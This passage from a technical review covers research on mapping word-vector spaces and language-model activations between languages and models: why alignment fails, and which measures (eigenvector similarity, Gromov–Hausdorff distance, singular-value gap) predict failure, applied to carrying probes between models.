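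| None | 0.2% | 2.26 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.69 |
| Free linear map with offset | 81.4% | 0.44 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.46 |

The rotation found the most sentences even though it had the largest error of the three fitted maps. Overfitting can't explain this, because the free map also had a lower error than the rotation on held-out sentences. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the free map lowers its error by rescaling axes unevenly, which distorts angles.

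A single axis shows how this can happen. If two records of the same quantity again each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the regression has a slope of 0.5 and an average squared error of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. A rotation that lines up the two axes has to keep a slope of 1, so its error is 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The regression is closer on average, but it halves the spread along this axis, whereas it would keep 90% of the spread along an axis with a correlation of 0.9. The vectors for two sentences that differ mainly along the poorly predicted axis then point in almost the same direction, which makes it harder to tell which sentence is the right match.

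This problem affects a probe less, because halving all its scores leaves their order unchanged. The rotation's better retrieval results are therefore not a reason to expect it to carry a probe better than ridge regression would.

Retrieval was even better in the middle of the models. At layer 8, the rotation from English to French found 98% of sentences among a larger pool of about 5,000 candidates, and the one from English to Arabic found 92%. But for English and four other languages at that layer, the rotation's error was 79–93% as large as the target activations, and about 70% of the error's squared size lay outside the target's 50 main directions. A map can therefore pass a demanding retrieval test while reproducing only the main directions.

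Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a model could use the rotated activations. They ran the English model on a prompt about one country's capital and the German model on a prompt about another's. They then replaced the German model's activations at the country's name with rotated English ones, from a chosen layer onwards. In 85% of cases, the German model gave a higher probability to the capital of the country in the English prompt, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model itself and about 50% for random vectors. Across five target languages, the rotation succeeded in 66–85% of cases. Success meant only that the capital became more likely; the model might still not have named it. They had fitted the rotation on whole sentences, but it also worked unchanged on single words.

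These rotations all connect small models of the same design. For five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, Zhou and colleagues reported only a similarity score that rotations don't change. It averaged 0.71 for matching sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones. The difference suggests that a good map between the models exists, but the score doesn't test one.

### What the successes had in common

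The best results came from related languages. In the Goldfish models, similarity was lower between languages whose grammars differed more (rank correlation −0.64). Mikolov and colleagues got only 10% accuracy from English to Vietnamese, even with billions of words of text, though they attributed this partly to the many synonyms among the Vietnamese entries. Differences between languages aren't an obstacle when two language models are given the same English prompts.

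The map also worked better when the two languages' training texts were similar. Conneau and colleagues compared English–Italian embeddings from general web text with embeddings from Wikipedia, whose editions cover many of the same subjects. With a dictionary and the same kind of rotation, precision at 1 was 44.9% for the web text and 63.7% for Wikipedia. The Wikipedia embeddings also came from a newer algorithm, which accounted for only about two points of the 19-point difference.

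In each of these translation experiments, the researchers used the same training algorithm for both languages. Their high scores are therefore only weak evidence that a linear map would work between spaces produced by different algorithms, and probe developers often want to move probes between models whose designs and training methods differ.

Finally, the methods worked best on frequent words. Rare words get fewer updates in training and may appear in different contexts in each language, so Conneau and colleagues fitted their final rotation only on frequent words. When Mikolov and colleagues used large news corpora, the correct Spanish translation was among the five nearest words for 75% of English words just beyond the 5,000 most frequent, but for only about 60% of those ranked 15,000 to 19,000. With their smaller corpora, the figure for the rarer words was 25%.

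## How the match between languages broke down

By the end of 2017, a rotation could translate words between English and Spanish without any dictionary. Other researchers soon tried the same methods on more distant languages and less similar texts, and accuracy often fell to zero. Such a failure can mean that the two spaces have different shapes, that a good map exists but the algorithm didn't find it, or that the test dictionary counts correct translations as errors. A developer whose probe fails when carried to a new model has to distinguish between much the same possibilities.

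### Three changes that reduced accuracy to zero

In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tested Conneau and colleagues' dictionary-free method, changing the language, the subject matter of the text or the training algorithm. The method trains a map against a discriminator. For comparison, they fitted rotations to words spelled the same in both languages, a rough dictionary that takes no effort to make. The table gives precision at 1.

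| Language pair | No dictionary | Identically spelled words |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% |

The Finnish Wikipedia is small, but vectors from a Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words also scored 0%. Usable rotations still existed for all three failed languages, since identically spelled words were enough to find them. About one in ten dictionary-free runs with different random starts also did as well for these languages as for Turkish.

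To vary the subject matter, the researchers trained vectors on parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents, with 1.1 million sentences from each. The English and Spanish vectors aligned when both were trained on the same kind of text, but accuracy was close to zero when they weren't. Using identically spelled words again gave reasonable results in many of the mismatched cases.

Changing the algorithm seemed the smallest of the three changes. Both sets of vectors came from the same software, but the English ones were trained by predicting a word's neighbours and the Spanish ones by predicting a word from its neighbours. Accuracy fell from 81.9% to 0%, even though the new Spanish vectors matched human judgements of word similarity about as well as the old ones. Changing other training settings while keeping the same algorithm lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

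### Good maps that the search missed

Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, used only English. They trained five algorithms on two separate samples of the English Wikipedia and tried to match each word's vector in one set with the same word's vector in another. The dictionary-free method matched at least 99% of test words when the same algorithm had produced both sets, but none for any of the ten pairs of different algorithms. A rotation fitted on 5,000 known words, however, matched 96.7–99.9% for those ten pairs.

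The failure therefore came entirely from the search. Normalising and centring the vectors didn't help. When the algorithms differed, the discriminator quickly learned to separate the two sets of words, and the map never improved enough to make them hard to tell apart. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the search gets stuck in one of many poor solutions, but they leave the cause open.

The earlier translation experiments had used one algorithm for both languages. Their result shows that a rotation can also connect spaces from quite different algorithms, at least for 300-entry word vectors trained on similar English text.

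A better search helped with Finnish. Artetxe and colleagues ran the discriminator method ten times on one set of English–Finnish vectors and got an average accuracy of 0.4%, while their own dictionary-free method succeeded every time. But when Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues ran the dictionary-free method on all 210 ordered pairs of 15 languages in *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (2019), it failed on 87, including every pair with Korean or Thai as the source.

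When given a small dictionary of 500 or 1,000 word pairs to start from, the same procedure didn't fail on any of the 210 language pairs, and it scored higher than the dictionary-free version on all of them. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, an average in which a correct translation counts as 1 if ranked first, 1/2 if ranked second, and so on. From Basque to Turkish, for example, starting with 500 word pairs raised the score from 0.000 to 0.189.

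Most of the benefit came from using the small dictionary to build a larger one. With 1,000 pairs, translations from Finnish scored 0.117 on average after a single fit and 0.329 after repeated refitting. Distant languages still scored lower than close ones, even with 5,000 pairs. The average was 0.148 from Thai and 0.356 from Norwegian, so a good search doesn't remove every difference between spaces.

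More data can even make it harder to map two languages without a dictionary while making it easier with one. In *IsoVec*, Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) mapped Bengali vectors to English ones trained on 1 million lines of news, then on 93 million. With the larger English set, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 16.0% when the mapping used a dictionary, but fell from 11.9% to 5.9% when it didn't.

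### Differences in text and training

Experiments that use a proper dictionary give a better idea of how much the spaces themselves differ. The Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil vectors came from news. When Marchisio and colleagues replaced the 93 million lines of English news with 34 million lines of general web text, dictionary-based accuracy fell from 16.0% to 10.5% for Bengali, from 13.5% to 10.0% for Ukrainian and from 11.0% to 8.4% for Tamil. The web corpus was smaller than the news corpus it replaced, but even 1 million lines of English news had given better results than the web text for all three languages. Mismatched subject matter therefore worsens the fit, though much less than the zero scores from dictionary-free methods suggest.

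Training on too little text also makes spaces differ. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) mapped English vectors trained on small samples of Wikipedia to English vectors trained on all of it. They needed 1 million sentences before every frequent word matched itself, and 5 million for rarer words. When they used the full text but trained for less time, frequent words needed 400 million words of training to match perfectly, and rarer words needed 600 million. Both spaces were English, so differences between languages can't explain the errors below these amounts.

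The effect of a small corpus is easy to mistake for an effect of language. With full Wikipedias, mapping from English scored 0.572 for Spanish and 0.066 for Quechua, again in mean reciprocal rank. The Quechua Wikipedia is tiny, so the researchers then trained on random samples of about 400,000 words for both languages. Spanish scored 0.037 and Quechua 0.054, so at that size Spanish was no easier to align with English than Quechua.

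### What remains of language distance

The same study compared Spanish with Basque, an unrelated language, and Galician, a closely related one. With full Wikipedias, Spanish scored 0.757 and Basque 0.466, a gap of 0.291. When the researchers matched the samples for size and topic, the gap was still 0.243. Galician's gap with Spanish was only 0.068 with full Wikipedias, and it disappeared in the matched samples.

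The researchers then reduced all words to their dictionary forms, because Basque and Spanish differ greatly in their word endings. The gap between their scores shrank to 0.129, which Vulić and colleagues take as evidence that factors other than language distance explain much of the original difference. But the gap shrank because Spanish became harder to align, dropping from 0.663 to 0.533. Basque did not improve, slipping from 0.420 to 0.404. The evidence that small corpora matter is strong, but most of the gap for Basque remained after controlling for corpus size and topic.

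Even distant languages can share a good space if they are trained together from the start. In *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019) compared two approaches using text with sentence-by-sentence translations. The first trained each language separately, then mapped one space to the other without a dictionary. The second trained the languages jointly, so that each word's vector was also trained to predict the neighbours of the word's translation. The table gives precision at 1 for translation into English.

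| Source language | Trained separately, then mapped | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| German | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| Italian | 64.1% | 71.5% |
| Finnish | 26.3% | 65.2% |

Joint training brought Finnish almost level with the other languages. But it used word-by-word alignments across the whole corpus, while the mapping method used none. The Finnish corpus was also the smallest, with 55 million English words compared with 308–503 million for the others. The 39-point gap for Finnish therefore combines the effects of language, corpus size and searching without a dictionary, which the experiment can't separate. *Isomorphic Cross-lingual Embeddings for Low-Resource Languages* followed up the comparison of shapes in 2022 and also found that jointly trained spaces resembled each other more than separately trained ones.

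### One map for the whole space

Even with a dictionary, a single linear map may suit some parts of a space better than others. In *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, Nakashole and Flauger (2018) picked seven English words and defined the neighbourhood of each as the words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to it. They fitted a separate English–German map to each neighbourhood and another to all the neighbourhoods together. For five of the seven neighbourhoods, the table shows how often the correct translation was among the ten nearest words.

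| Test words near | Map fitted near "multivitamins" | Map fitted near the test words | Map fitted on all neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| multivitamins | 68.2% | 68.2% | 58.3% |
| antibiotic | 67.3% | 72.7% | 61.1% |
| disease | 59.2% | 73.4% | 69.3% |
| dinosaur | 14.7% | 77.1% | 63.2% |
| Copenhagen | 31.2% | 67.4% | 38.5% |

Nakashole and Flauger conclude that the true map is not linear, but the drop from 68.2% to 14.7% is weak evidence for this. Words related to vitamins probably vary little along many of the 300 axes, so a map fitted on them is poorly determined there. It could fail on words about dinosaurs even if a single linear map were exactly right for the whole space.

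The last two columns are more informative. The common map was trained on every word used to train the local maps, plus others, yet it did worse than the local map in every neighbourhood. If one linear map suited the whole space, the additional words should have helped. The local maps may have done better partly because their task was easier, since they learned only to tell nearby words apart.

The local maps' advantage was also uneven. In a repeat with Swedish, the common map did slightly better than the local one in three of seven neighbourhoods. The local maps gained most around names, with gains of 29 points near "Copenhagen", 33 near the surname "Kristoffersen" in Swedish, and 28 near "Giovannini" in Portuguese. Names are an unusual part of the vocabulary, and they also distorted the test dictionaries.

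### Errors in the test dictionaries

Many of these experiments took their test words from dictionaries that Conneau and colleagues had generated automatically. In *Lost in Evaluation*, Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019) had speakers of five languages check those dictionaries. About a quarter of the entries were proper nouns, which have no meaning to translate. A name's vector depends on what each corpus contains about the person or place it names. The same 279 names matched 89% of the time between English and German but only 51% between English and Danish, whose Wikipedia is less than a tenth the size of the German one.

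With vectors from less similar German and English corpora, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 37.6% on names, but only from 69.0% to 64.0% on ordinary nouns. A score that mixes names and ordinary nouns can make a modest change in the vector spaces look much larger.

The dictionaries also left out many correct translations. For the English word "joke", one system returned the Bulgarian for "joke" and another the Bulgarian for "the joke", but only the first counted as correct. On the English–Bulgarian test, the first system appeared to be 6.7 points better. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues checked the disputed words by hand and put the difference at 0.1 points, although their reported percentages give about 0.8. By either figure, most of the apparent advantage came from gaps in the dictionary.

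Such errors can change which method looks best, and they lower accuracy for languages whose words have many forms. But they can't explain a score of zero, because a dictionary with gaps still contains many correct entries that a good map would match.

### Remedies beyond a small dictionary

If the true map between two languages is non-linear, a non-linear map should do better than a linear one. In *LNMAP*, Mohiuddin, Bari and Joty (2020) trained a network for each language to re-encode its word vectors, and further small networks to translate between the two encodings. With 1,000 word pairs, their method averaged 43.4% across ten languages with few resources, translating in both directions. The best earlier method given the same pairs averaged 38.2%, and the dictionary-free method of Artetxe and colleagues averaged 41.5%. With 5,000 pairs, the lead over the best earlier method was only 1.1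 points.

Non-linearity accounts for only part of this gain. Switching to linear encoders lowered the average from 43.4% to 42.1%. For five languages with ample resources, including Spanish and German, the linear encoders did better, at 68.8% against 66.2%. In separate tests on Tamil and Bengali, replacing the non-linear translation step with a linear one lowered scores by at most a point, though the encoders stayed non-linear. Replacing that step with a plain rotation lowered scores by 6–12 points, but that loss can't all be due to linearity because a rotation also rules out stretching.

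Another approach is to train the spaces to match. In *IsoVec*, Marchisio and colleagues kept the English vectors fixed and trained the other language's vectors with an added penalty that grew with the distance between known translations after the best rotation. They also initialized the vectors of words with known translations to those of their English equivalents. The table gives precision at 1.

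| Source language | Ordinary training | IsoVec | Ordinary training, mismatched English | IsoVec, mismatched English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 15.2% | 16.9% | 10.5% | 15.5% |
| Ukrainian | 14.4% | 17.1% | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| Tamil | 11.6% | 11.8% | 8.4% | 10.9% |

In the last two columns, the English vectors came from web text and a different implementation of the algorithm. IsoVec recovered all or most of the accuracy lost to this mismatch. Another version used no dictionary in training or mapping. It only pushed the vectors of the 2,000 most frequent words in each language toward a similar overall pattern of similarities. Under the same mismatch, it raised accuracy for Bengali and Ukrainian from 0% to about 13%, and for Tamil to 7%.

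The absolute scores remained low, partly because the corpora were small. Ali, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *GRI*, reported 20.5% for Bengali, 28.0% for Ukrainian and 19.0% for Tamil after also linking words with similar meanings during training. But they built those links from a word list that included the English side of the test dictionary, so the improvement may be overstated.

### Which causes apply to language models

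Distance between languages and the lack of a dictionary were two of the most damaging conditions, but neither has a counterpart when someone carries a probe between two language models that can read the same prompts. The many 0% scores from dictionary-free methods are therefore a poor guide to how often a carried probe will fail.

Language models, like word vectors, can differ in their training text, the length of their training and their design. In the word-vector experiments, changing the algorithm did little harm when the text was similar and the researchers had known pairs to fit on. Mismatched text reduced accuracy by a quarter to a third, even with a dictionary. If language models behave similarly, a difference in training data should be a greater concern than a difference in design. This inference is tentative because word vectors are much simpler than a language model's activations.

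Large language models train on far more text than the 5 million sentences that English word vectors needed, so an overall shortage of text is unlikely to be the problem. A shortage could still matter for subjects that rarely appear in training, just as rare words needed five times as much text as frequent ones.

Sadeghi and Becker's maps were also fitted in one region and used in another, and they fitted Wikipedia sentences better than the texts used to test the probes. Whether this happens because the true map is nonlinear or because suitable examples were missing, a developer can add unlabelled texts that resemble those the probe will monitor. IsoVec trains word vectors to match, but a developer who has to work with two finished models cannot retrain them in this way.

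Gaps in a translation dictionary correspond to wrong labels in a probe's test set, such as a safe answer that a grading model labeled unsafe. Wrong labels can make a carried probe look worse than it is. Testing the target model's own probe on the same labels helps show how much of the loss comes from the transfer.

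## Measurements that predicted failure between languages

Researchers usually learned that an alignment had failed only after running it and checking its translations against a dictionary. Between 2017 and 2020, they proposed several measurements that might detect failure earlier, or without a dictionary. Most compare the shapes of the two spaces before anyone fits a map, and one checks an existing map.

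| Measurement | What goes in | Needs a dictionary? | Needs a fitted map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector similarity | Links between neighbouring words in each language | Yes at first, not in later versions | No |
| Gromov–Hausdorff distance | Distances among the frequent words of each language | No | No |
| Relational similarity | Cosines among words with known translations | Yes | No |
| Singular-value gap | Spread of each language's vectors along its main axes | No | No |
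| Effective condition number | The same spreads | No | No |
| Mean cosine of translations | Mapped words and the translations chosen for them | No | Yes |

### Neighbour graphs

Linking every word to its nearest neighbours turns a space into a graph. If two languages' spaces had exactly the same shape, the links among a set of English words would match the links among their translations. Søgaard and colleagues compared these graphs for ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, and the graphs matched in only one sample. They therefore needed a measure of how much two graphs differ.

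Their measure starts from the graph's Laplacian L, a square table with one row and one column for each word. Each diagonal entry is the number of links that word has. Every other entry is −1 if its two words share a link and 0 if they don't. The eigenvalues of L are the numbers λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Lv = λv. They summarise the graph's overall structure and don't depend on the order in which the words are listed.

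For each graph, count how many of the largest eigenvalues it takes to reach 90% of their total, and let k be the smaller of the two counts. With the eigenvalues of the two graphs written λ and μ, largest first, the score is

Δ = (λ₁ − μ₁)² + … + (λₖ − μₖ)²

The usual name, eigenvector similarity, is misleading, because the measure compares eigenvalues and a higher score means less similar graphs.

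Suppose that in one language "cat" links to "dog" and "dog" links to "wolf", but "cat" does not link to "wolf". This graph is a path, and its Laplacian has rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1) and eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0. In the other language all three words link to one another, which makes a triangle with eigenvalues 3, 3 and 0. The largest eigenvalue is 75% of the path's total and 50% of the triangle's, so reaching 90% takes the two largest eigenvalues in each graph. The score is (3 − 3)² + (1 − 3)² = 4. If both graphs were paths, it would be 0.

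A score of 0 doesn't prove a match, because graphs with different links can share all their eigenvalues. The eigenvalues also don't depend on which word is where, so the score would still be 0 if the second language had a path with the word for "cat" in the middle. A high score is firmer evidence of a mismatch, because identical graphs always have identical eigenvalues.

Søgaard and colleagues built graphs of ten words from a dictionary and scored how much they differed from the graphs of the listed translations. Across eight language pairs, the score correlated at −0.89 with the accuracy of Conneau and colleagues' dictionary-free method. That method failed on three pairs, English with Greek, Estonian and Finnish, which scored 5.01, 6.61 and 7.33. No other pair scored above 3.98.

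The score was a weaker predictor of whether a usable map existed. Calculated from the same published figures, its correlation with the accuracy of rotations fitted on identically spelled words is only −0.69. Greek had a much worse score than Turkish (5.01 against 3.14), yet those rotations were slightly more accurate for Greek.

### The worst-matched word

Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, used a measure that depends on the worst-matched word. Lay one space over the other and find the distance from each word to the nearest word of the other language, whether or not it is a translation. The largest of these distances is the Hausdorff distance:

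H(X, Y) = max{ maxₓ min_y d(x, y), max_y minₓ d(x, y) }

The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is the smallest value of H that any combination of shifts, rotations and reflections can produce. Computing it requires no dictionary. Patra and colleagues computed it for the 5,000 most frequent words of each language, after centring the vectors and scaling them to length 1.

Finding the best rotation exactly is not feasible, so the score is an approximation that gives a lower bound. Each word begins as its own cluster. As a distance threshold rises, two clusters merge once a word in one is within the threshold of a word in the other. This gives a list of merging distances for each language. The score is the largest difference between paired distances when the two lists are matched to make that difference as small as possible.

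Three words at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line merge at distances 1 and 2. Three words at positions 0, 1 and 2 merge at distances 1 and 1, so the score between the two arrangements is 1. Three words at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1 also merge at distances 1 and 1, so the approximation gives the triangle and the evenly spaced line a score of 0, although no rotation turns one into the other.

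The table shows the nine pairs for which Patra and colleagues had test dictionaries. The dictionary-free method is again the one from Conneau and colleagues, and the last column gives results for a method that used a dictionary.

| Language pair | Gromov–Hausdorff distance | Eigenvector similarity | Accuracy, no dictionary | Accuracy, with dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 0.17 | 4.1 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
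| English–Spanish | 0.20 | 5.9 | 81.7% | 84.1% |
| Spanish–French | 0.24 | 4.1 | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| English–Ukrainian | 0.34 | 11.7 | 29.1% | 38.3% |
| English–Russian | 0.44 | 14.7 | 44.0% | 57.9% |
| English–Swedish | 0.46 | 7.3 | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| English–Greek | 0.47 | 11.5 | 37.9% | 47.6% |
| English–Hindi | 0.50 | 7.7 | 34.6% | 37.3% |
| English–Korean | 0.92 | 6.6 | 5.1% | 37.5% |

The Gromov–Hausdorff distance correlated at −0.87 with dictionary-free accuracy, compared with −0.61 for eigenvector similarity. The comparison favoured eigenvector similarity, because Patra and colleagues tried it with five vocabulary sizes and kept the best. Eigenvector similarity still did not predict the Korean failure, and its worst score, 16.4, was for Russian and Ukrainian, which are closely related.

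Most of the −0.87 correlation comes from the three easy pairs at the top of the table and Korean at the bottom. Among the five pairs in between, accuracy doesn't fall as the distance grows. Ukrainian has the smallest distance of the five and the lowest dictionary-free accuracy. For three methods that used a dictionary, the correlation weakened to between −0.73 and −0.76. Korean had by far the largest distance, but a dictionary raised its accuracy from 5.1% to 37.5%, about level with Hindi. Like Søgaard and colleagues' score, the distance predicted a failed search better than it predicted how good a map could be.

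### Similarities between known translations

Relational similarity uses a dictionary to check whether words that are close in one language have translations that are close in the other. Vulić and colleagues adapted it from earlier work. For every two words from one language in a list of translation pairs, they compute the cosine between the words and the cosine between their translations. Relational similarity is the correlation between these two sets of cosines, so 1 means a perfect match. A list of 1,000 translation pairs gives 499,500 cosines per language.

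Suppose the English cosines are 0.8 for "cat" and "dog", 0.1 for "cat" and "car", and 0.2 for "dog" and "car". If the corresponding Spanish cosines are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, relational similarity is 0.96. If the dictionary wrongly swaps the Spanish words for "dog" and "car", the Spanish cosines become 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and relational similarity falls to −0.48. Unlike a comparison of eigenvalues, the measure depends on which words the dictionary pairs.

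Vulić and colleagues used relational similarity to follow a single language pair as they changed the amount of text or training. They warned that absolute scores from different language pairs are not directly comparable, and they didn't report a correlation with accuracy across pairs. Relational similarity and translation accuracy both rose as the training text grew, but relational similarity kept rising after accuracy had levelled off.

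### Spread along the main axes

Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *The Secret is in the Spectra*, ignored neighbours and compared how widely each language's vectors spread along their principal axes. They centred the vectors of the 200,000 most frequent words and computed the singular values. Each singular value is the square root of the summed squares along one axis. With the two languages' values written σ and τ, both sorted from largest to smallest, the singular-value gap is

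SVG = Σᵢ (ln σᵢ − ln τᵢ)²

If two languages have singular values of (4, 3, 2, 0.1) and (4, 3, 1, 0.1), only the third values differ, so the gap is (ln 2)², or 0.48. For translation, Dubossarsky and colleagues used only the 40 largest of the 300 values.

They also measured how sensitive a space is to noise. The ordinary condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is 40 for the first language in the example. But the smallest value may itself be noise, so they divided by the last value that matters. To find it, convert the singular values to shares of their total, pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ, and compute the effective rank:

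r = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), rounded down

For (4, 3, 2, 0.1), the exponential is 3.03, so r = 3 and the effective condition number is 4/2 = 2. The combined score for two languages with effective condition numbers κ₁ and κ₂ is their harmonic mean, 2κ₁κ₂/(κ₁ + κ₂). Values of 2 and 6 give a score of 3, which is closer to the smaller value than their ordinary average of 4 is.

Both scores can be computed without a dictionary, but neither can confirm a match. Randomly shuffling a language's vectors among its words would ruin every translation but leave all the singular values unchanged. The effective condition number doesn't compare the two spaces, so two identical copies of a noise-sensitive space would get a bad score even though the map between them is perfect.

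### Several measures on the same pairs

Earlier correlations came from eight to ten language pairs. Dubossarsky and colleagues tested the measures on 556 pairs, using existing accuracy results and some new ones. The table gives correlations between the logarithm of each measure's scores and the logarithm of the accuracy of a rotation fitted on a dictionary. The first collection is mostly independent of English, the second is mostly centred on it, and the third covers eight languages.

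| Measurement | 420 pairs, two groups of 15 languages | 108 pairs, mostly with English | 28 pairs, eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular-value gap | −0.74 | −0.60 | −0.59 |
| Effective condition number | −0.79 | −0.46 | −0.74 |
| Gromov–Hausdorff distance | −0.41 | −0.43 | −0.47 |
| Eigenvector similarity | −0.51 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Geographic distance | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.22 |

Here eigenvector similarity used the 10,000 most frequent words of each language instead of a dictionary. Both it and the Gromov–Hausdorff distance did much worse than in the small studies. For a dictionary-free method, their correlations were between −0.28 and −0.50. The method was Artetxe and colleagues' rather than Conneau and colleagues', which may explain part of the drop. In the two larger collections, the geographic distance between the languages' speakers predicted the accuracy of fitted rotations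 better than either measure did.

The singular-value gap was the most consistent predictor. Its correlation with log accuracy was −0.74, so it accounts for about 55% of the variation. Combining the two singular-value scores with geographic distance, family-tree distance and grammatical differences raised the correlation to 0.91 in the largest collection.

These figures probably overstate how well the scores would predict a new case. Each language in the two groups appears in at least 28 of the 420 pairs, so one language with unusual vectors can affect many data points. When Dubossarsky and colleagues fixed one language and compared its 14 possible partners, the average correlation for the singular-value gap was between −0.53 and −0.57. They also kept 40 singular values because that improved the correlations by about 10%, and chose the harmonic mean partly for the same reason. Both choices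 may fit these data better than other data.

### A check on a finished map

The dictionary-free method of Conneau and colleagues produced a different map at each stage of training, and they needed to choose the best one without a dictionary. They took the 10,000 most frequent source words, mapped them and found a translation for each with the hub-corrected score. The criterion is the average cosine between the mapped words and these translations:

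C = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(Wxᵢ, yₜ₍ᵢ₎)

where W is the map, n is 10,000 and t(i) is the translation chosen for word i. A higher average means that more words land close to some word in the other language.

Conneau and colleagues used this average to decide when to stop training and which settings to use, and found that it tracked accuracy better than the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of word vectors must move to match the other. Their evidence is a plot of one training run in which the average and accuracy rise and fall together. They gave no correlation coefficient. *Unsupervised Word Translation Pairing using Refinement based Point Set Registration* (2020) extended the average to 25,000 words and to similarities in both spaces, and found that this version tracked accuracy better than the original.

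The criterion can miss errors because a wrong translation can still be a close neighbour. Patra and colleagues found that the dictionary-free method translated "aunt" into the Russian for "grandmother" and "Uruguay" into the Russian for "Argentina". Such errors would lower the average cosine only slightly. A map could therefore score well even if it put every group of related words in the right region but mixed up the words within each group.

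In *A Resource-Free Evaluation Metric for Cross-Lingual Word Embeddings Based on Graph Modularity*, Fujinuma, Boyd-Graber and Paul (2019) proposed another check that needs a map but no dictionary. They put the words of both languages in one graph, linked each word to its three nearest neighbours, and compared the share of links within a language with the share expected by chance. An excess means that the languages still occupy separate parts of the space. Across five mapping methods and four languages paired with English, this excess correlated with accuracy at −0.79, but it was too coarse to rank methods with similar scores. The two dictionary-free methods had average scores of 0.431 and 0.432, and the one with the slightly worse score translated more words correctly (12.9% against 11.8%).

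### Choosing between versions of one language pair

A developer usually has one pair of spaces and several ways of preparing them, so a useful score should also show which preparation works best for that pair. Marchisio and colleagues tested this with their IsoVec training, which pushes one language's vectors toward the shape of another's. For each of three languages paired with English, they took 25 sets of vectors, five from each of five training methods, and correlated the sets' scores with their accuracy.

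| Measurement | Expected sign | Bengali | Ukrainian | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational similarity | + | −0.03 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| Gromov–Hausdorff distance | − | 0.28 | −0.23 | 0.27 |
| Eigenvector similarity | − | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Only the Gromov–Hausdorff distance for Ukrainian had a more than negligible relationship with accuracy in the expected direction. The method that directly maximised relational similarity raised it from 0.27 to 0.47 for Tamil, but accuracy fell from 11.6% to 10.3%. The most accurate Ukrainian vectors had an eigenvector score of 77, compared with 50 for vectors from ordinary training, even though a higher score should mean a worse match.

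This test was hard because average accuracy differed by less than two points among the five methods for each language, and some methods had optimised one of the scores being tested. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that the measures may work when spaces differ a lot but be too insensitive when they differ a little. Ali and colleagues also found that relational similarity did not reliably track the relative gains from their training methods.

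### Scores that change with preparation

The scores also depend on how many dimensions the vectors have. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) kept only the main principal components of the vectors for English and four distant languages. Eigenvector scores fell sharply, which should mean a better match, but a space with fewer dimensions also holds less information for telling words apart. As they gradually restored dimensions, their method's accuracy from English to Thai rose from 10.4% at 100 dimensions to 21.6% at 300. From English to Spanish, it rose from 40.3% at 50 dimensions to 82.4% at 300.

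Fewer dimensions can still help the search get started. When Søgaard and colleagues trained vectors with 40 entries instead of 300, accuracy without a dictionary rose from about zero to 24.2% for Greek, 15.3% for Finnish and 13.5% for Estonian. But it fell from 81.9% to 50.3% for Spanish and from 46.8% to 20.1% for Polish. A better eigenvector score may therefore mean that a search is more likely to succeed, even as the best achievable accuracy falls.

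Centring and scaling the vectors can also change these measurements. Vulić and colleagues found that unprocessed English and Spanish vectors were much less alike than processed ones by Gromov–Hausdorff distance, especially for rare words early in training. Centring can change relational similarity, but scaling every vector to length 1 can't, because cosines don't depend on length. Doubling the length of every vector in one language changes the singular-value gap without changing the shape of the space. For two identical spaces, the gap over 40 singular values would rise from 0 to 40 × (ln 2)², or about 19.2. Dubossarsky and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling all word vectors to length 1.

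A bad spectrum sometimes points to a problem that is easy to fix. In the vectors that Li and colleagues used, the largest axis held 97% of the variance for Japanese and 49% for Chinese, compared with 7% for English. Removing that axis raised accuracy from 1.0% to 47.6% for English to Japanese and from 0.1% to 40.2% for English to Chinese. Dictionary-free alignment from English also failed for Vietnamese and Thai, although the largest axis held only 9% of the variance in Vietnamese and 11% in Thai. These two languages needed the gradual increase in dimensions as well as the removal of the axis. Checking only the largest axis would have caught two of the four problems.

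### Stopping a doomed alignment

Four of the measurements could have predicted failure before anyone fitted a map or obtained a dictionary: the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, the singular-value gap, the effective condition number and the later version of eigenvector similarity. Of these, the singular-value gap has the best record. The mean cosine of translations is available only after a run, so it can't prevent a wasted one, but it could stop someone from using the resulting map.

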